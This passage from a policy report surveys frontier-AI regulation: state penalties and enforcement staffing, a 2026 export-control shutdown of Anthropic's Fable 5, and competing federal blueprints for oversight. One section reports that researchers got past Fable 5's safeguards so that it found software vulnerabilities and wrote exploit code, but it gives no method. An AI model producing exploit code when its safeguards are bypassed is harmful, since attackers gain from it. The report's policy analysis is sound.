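| $1 million (California; first violation elsewhere) | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| 3% of turnover (EU) | 3%, or $600 million | 11 days |

The comparison may exaggerate how weak the state penalties are, since a company could commit several violations at once. The Illinois bill does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or as a new one each day. A company also has to consider the consequences of a public trial, which could force its executives to explain their decisions under oath. Still, delaying an important model by a few days could easily cost more than the maximum penalty for a single violation, so a company that cared only about money would pay the fine.

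Larger fines would do little good if nobody could detect a breach, and New York has begun hiring people to do this. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the state financial regulator's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only in September 2026. The regulator's technology and cybersecurity staff were already helping, and the state said that more people would join DIGIT within months. Large developers must send DIGIT summaries of internal risks every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement team on November 17. Both offices will have had little time to prepare before the RAISE Act takes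 effect.

A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre could give New York the expertise to recognise a bad framework. The state will still have no power to refuse one, so the centre's criticism can have an effect only through publicity, new rules or a lawsuit.

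In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for its work on earthquakes and wildfires. Ziosi and colleagues think the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also note that one contributor to their report went on to join the Office of Emergency Services, while others went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The state is plainly competing for specialists with the companies it oversees, though these few moves are too small a sample to describe the whole labour market.

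The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025. Many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, so the number who could examine a frontier model was much smaller. The office can hire outside evaluators, but its own staff must still know what to ask them to test and whether to trust the results. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so they can pay for such staff without seeking tax money each year.

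## US federal intervention and proposals for a permanent AI backstop

The state laws do not let any official keep an AI model off the market for having safeguards that are too weak, but in June 2026 the federal government used its power over exports to take two models off the market. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes what has followed as a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion, although Conner works at a left-leaning think tank. The White House rejects that conclusion, and ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official told CNBC the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

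### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

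A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

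The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reported that when it gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government has published no evidence against it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the model was not uniquely dangerous. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official anonymously told Politico that the order was a last resort and that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate.

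Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity.

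Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request before a model's release. OpenAI agreed, but its June 26 announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had made many changes during talks with officials (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after what it called a green light from the government.

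The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it.

### A usable power without published rules

The government clearly has real power over AI releases. It forced Anthropic to withdraw a product and probably made OpenAI more cooperative. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI was already discussing its models with the government and might have agreed to a short delay anyway. But the government requested the delay within two weeks of the shutdown of Anthropic's product, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that refusing was safe.

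The power is easy to use because one department can act under existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual public notice requirements and from ordinary judicial review. Individuals who wilfully violate export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, so a company will normally comply with a decision before contesting it.

The administration sent an export order to one company and a request to another, but never formally created a mandatory permit system. Just Security, a legal site, argued that courts would quickly block such a system if it had no basis in statute. When a company agrees to a request, however, there is usually no case for a court to decide.

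The episode gave other developers little idea of what to do differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern. The Commerce Department privately negotiated the terms for lifting the order, although it often explains export restrictions in public. Export controls usually target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, but this order covered a whole model. In October, outsiders still did not know which models the voluntary framework covered, who could read it, or whether developers that joined could keep sharing models with foreign governments.

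The government has good reason to keep some of its review process secret, because publishing a hacking test could help developers train their models to pass it. But it could classify the test questions and still publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal.

Secrecy about the standard can lead companies to do too much or too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can buy up to 10 units of safeguards at a cost of 1 each, and that a shutdown would cost it 15. If the government publishes a requirement of 6 units, the developer buys 6. If the requirement is secret and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, each unit lowers the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points, which saves an expected 1.5, so the developer buys all 10. But if it believes that half the government's decisions depend on politics instead of safeguards, each unit saves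 only 0.75, and it buys none.

Anthropic had reason to suspect that the shutdown was politically motivated. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were still fighting over the label in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the shutdown continued this feud. The government's restrictions on OpenAI and its decision to lift the controls within three weeks are evidence against that theory. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But without a published reason, nobody outside the government can rule out retaliation.

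### Three blueprints for a federal law

Both companies want Congress to replace this arrangement with a law. OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that criticised California's law as too weak, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill's details below come from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

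| | ARI | OpenAI | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Government examiners, later joined by accredited private verifiers | A federal institute before release, private auditors every year | Evaluators, who need no licence |
| Who can stop a release | Senior officials for 72 hours, longer if they go to court | Nobody | A court, at the government's request |
| What the government must show | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Not applicable | An imminent catastrophic risk |
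| State laws | States can go further | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks | Federal law overrides some state laws |

ARI's plan is the strictest. It covers companies that have started training a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the content. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The state laws cover only whether a company follows its framework.

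The regulator could raise the standards in each review but could not let the margin of safety fall. This would prevent companies from loosening their standards as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Such a rule could also lock in tests that turn out to be useless, but ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if advances in safety research kept the public equally safe.

Under ARI's plan, named senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, use or release in an emergency. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, so the government would have had until the same time on Monday to file its case. The order would have stayed in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

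A president could still misuse this power, since even three days offline can seriously harm a company. Congress would also have to prevent officials from issuing a new order each time the old one lapsed. ARI responds that the law would define the grounds for an order and judges would review the evidence. It also expects emergencies to be rare, because each framework would have to state in advance when the company must stop.

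OpenAI prefers a federal evaluator without the power to block a model. Congress would write the basic duties into law, starting from the three state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would develop technical standards. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

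The missed-deadline rule has the same weakness as the SEC's, because developers gain when the agency is overloaded and so would have less reason to support a larger budget for it. ARI's general objection to company-defined safety also applies, since a developer could go ahead with a release after a damning evaluation. OpenAI itself writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with leaving each release decision to the developer.

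OpenAI's defence is partly that a new institution that took on too much at once might do all of it badly, and that a slow review would discourage companies from releasing improvements in small steps. It also argues that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. These are good reasons to phase in a blocking power and define it narrowly, but weaker reasons for never having one, especially as OpenAI would also stop states from regulating the same risks.

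Anthropic wrote during the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under its draft bill, the government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

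The requirement to show imminent danger may be the bigger problem. If tests suggested that releasing a model carried a 5% chance of a catastrophe within two years, a judge might well find the danger too uncertain and too distant to count as imminent. Few people would accept that risk from a nuclear plant. The best argument for a strict standard is Anthropic's experience in June. The company warned that recalling models over every narrow way around their safeguards would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

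A shared scale for judging such flaws could help a court or regulator under any of these plans. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. But if the government adopted the scale unchanged, the industry would in effect write the test for when the government may intervene.

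### Government-licensed private verifiers

Alternatively, the government could license private organisations to do the checking. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed a far-reaching version called "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes and license private regulators to pursue them, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could attract experts by paying more than a public agency.

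The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to monitor the private regulators and withdraw licences from bad ones. To do this, the government needs much of the expertise it hoped the private regulators would supply.

ARI would give verifiers a smaller role. They could check whether a company followed its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework was adequate or impose a penalty. At first, government examiners would conduct every examination. If a capable market of verifiers developed, both the government and a verifier of the company's choice would examine each company. Eventually the government could assign a second verifier to take over most of its own examinations, but it would always conduct some itself. The regulator would pay verifiers from a fund it ran, and no single developer could account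 for too much of a verifier's income.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this design. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied private auditors who inspected factories for pollution. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether an AI model could deceive its testers, so rechecks might catch fewer errors in AI audits.

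OpenAI would also have CAISI certify private assessors, but its blueprint does not include comparable rules on who chooses and pays them.

### What has worked in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares American security rules for industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. It counts seven sets of rules but lists eight. It found more security gaps where a scheme lacked a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, reliable checks or effective penalties.

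The evidence is strongest for outside checks. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The department now requires many contractors to have an independent assessment. Health regulators also found lapses when they started auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves. These cases support the outside checks that ARI and OpenAI both favor over the current laws in California and New York.

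Outside checkers can fail too. Merchants that accept payment cards must have their networks scanned for weaknesses, but researchers found that some approved scanners missed known flaws and passed merchants with serious problems. Licensing AI verifiers would do little unless someone also tested them.

Several agencies had too few staff to do their work. The number of health data investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies became so slow that some agencies used unapproved ones. CAISI could become similarly understaffed and slow if Congress had it run a mandatory test without enough money. ARI and OpenAI each call for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, but Congress would have to renew the funding every year.

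ARI proposes that the whole law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it, so that a law about a fast-changing technology does not outlive its usefulness. Congress's auditor would review each part beforehand. The chemical security programme illustrates the risk of an expiry date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and in 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire, so officials can no longer enforce it. Even with the auditor's review, an industry that wanted to escape regulation under ARI's plan would only have to persuade Congress not to renew the law.

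The AI industry meets some of the conditions for successful self-regulation better than other industries do. It has so few leading developers that a few dozen examiners could get to know each one well, whereas American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations. But the industry has few agreed technical standards, and its published security policies draw on a mix of them. The government also has less leverage over AI developers than over nuclear operators, who cannot run a plant without a licence.

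Mitch and colleagues doubt that the AI industry could police itself without government powers behind it, citing electricity and payment cards. Electricity supports their view well, since the industry's own standards body asked Congress for the power to impose penalties. Payment cards are a weaker example, because Visa and Mastercard can fine or exclude a merchant under private contracts. Cloud providers could in theory do the same to AI developers, but the largest ones, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build models themselves or have invested heavily in companies that do.

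Mitch and colleagues rate a government-enforced system highest for security and compliance, but also as the most burdensome. These ratings are their own judgments. They had too little public data on actual security to tell which existing scheme protects best. They studied how to protect AI systems against theft, misuse and tampering, so their work does not show how well similar rules would work against a model that behaves dangerously on its own.

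### What Congress could change from January 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, including the committees that hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Conner wants hearings on the Anthropic order and the limited release of GPT-5.6. Committees could also demand the unpublished framework and discuss its classified parts in closed session. None of this requires Trump's signature. If the framework were published, developers would learn much of what they now have to guess, even if nothing else changed.

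A new law would normally need the president's signature, and he has little reason to give it. The current arrangement lets his administration act within hours and without explanation, whereas any of the three blueprints would limit what it could do. The companies have moved toward supporting a law because they learned in June that the government can control them without one. Their support might persuade some Republicans, but probably not enough to override a veto.

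Congress has more influence over spending bills, which the government needs every year. Lawmakers could use one to expand CAISI or require the Commerce Department to publish its procedures. Trump could veto that too, but he would risk a government shutdown. More money for CAISI would help under any of the blueprints and under the existing voluntary system.

Conner would accept a temporary presidential power to restrict a model, provided the law required disclosure and judicial review, and possibly let Congress override the decision. Two bills already introduced, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts at parts of this.

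A congressional override would probably achieve less than it seems to, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An order that expires automatically, as in ARI's plan, avoids this problem because the president has to go to court to keep the restriction in place.
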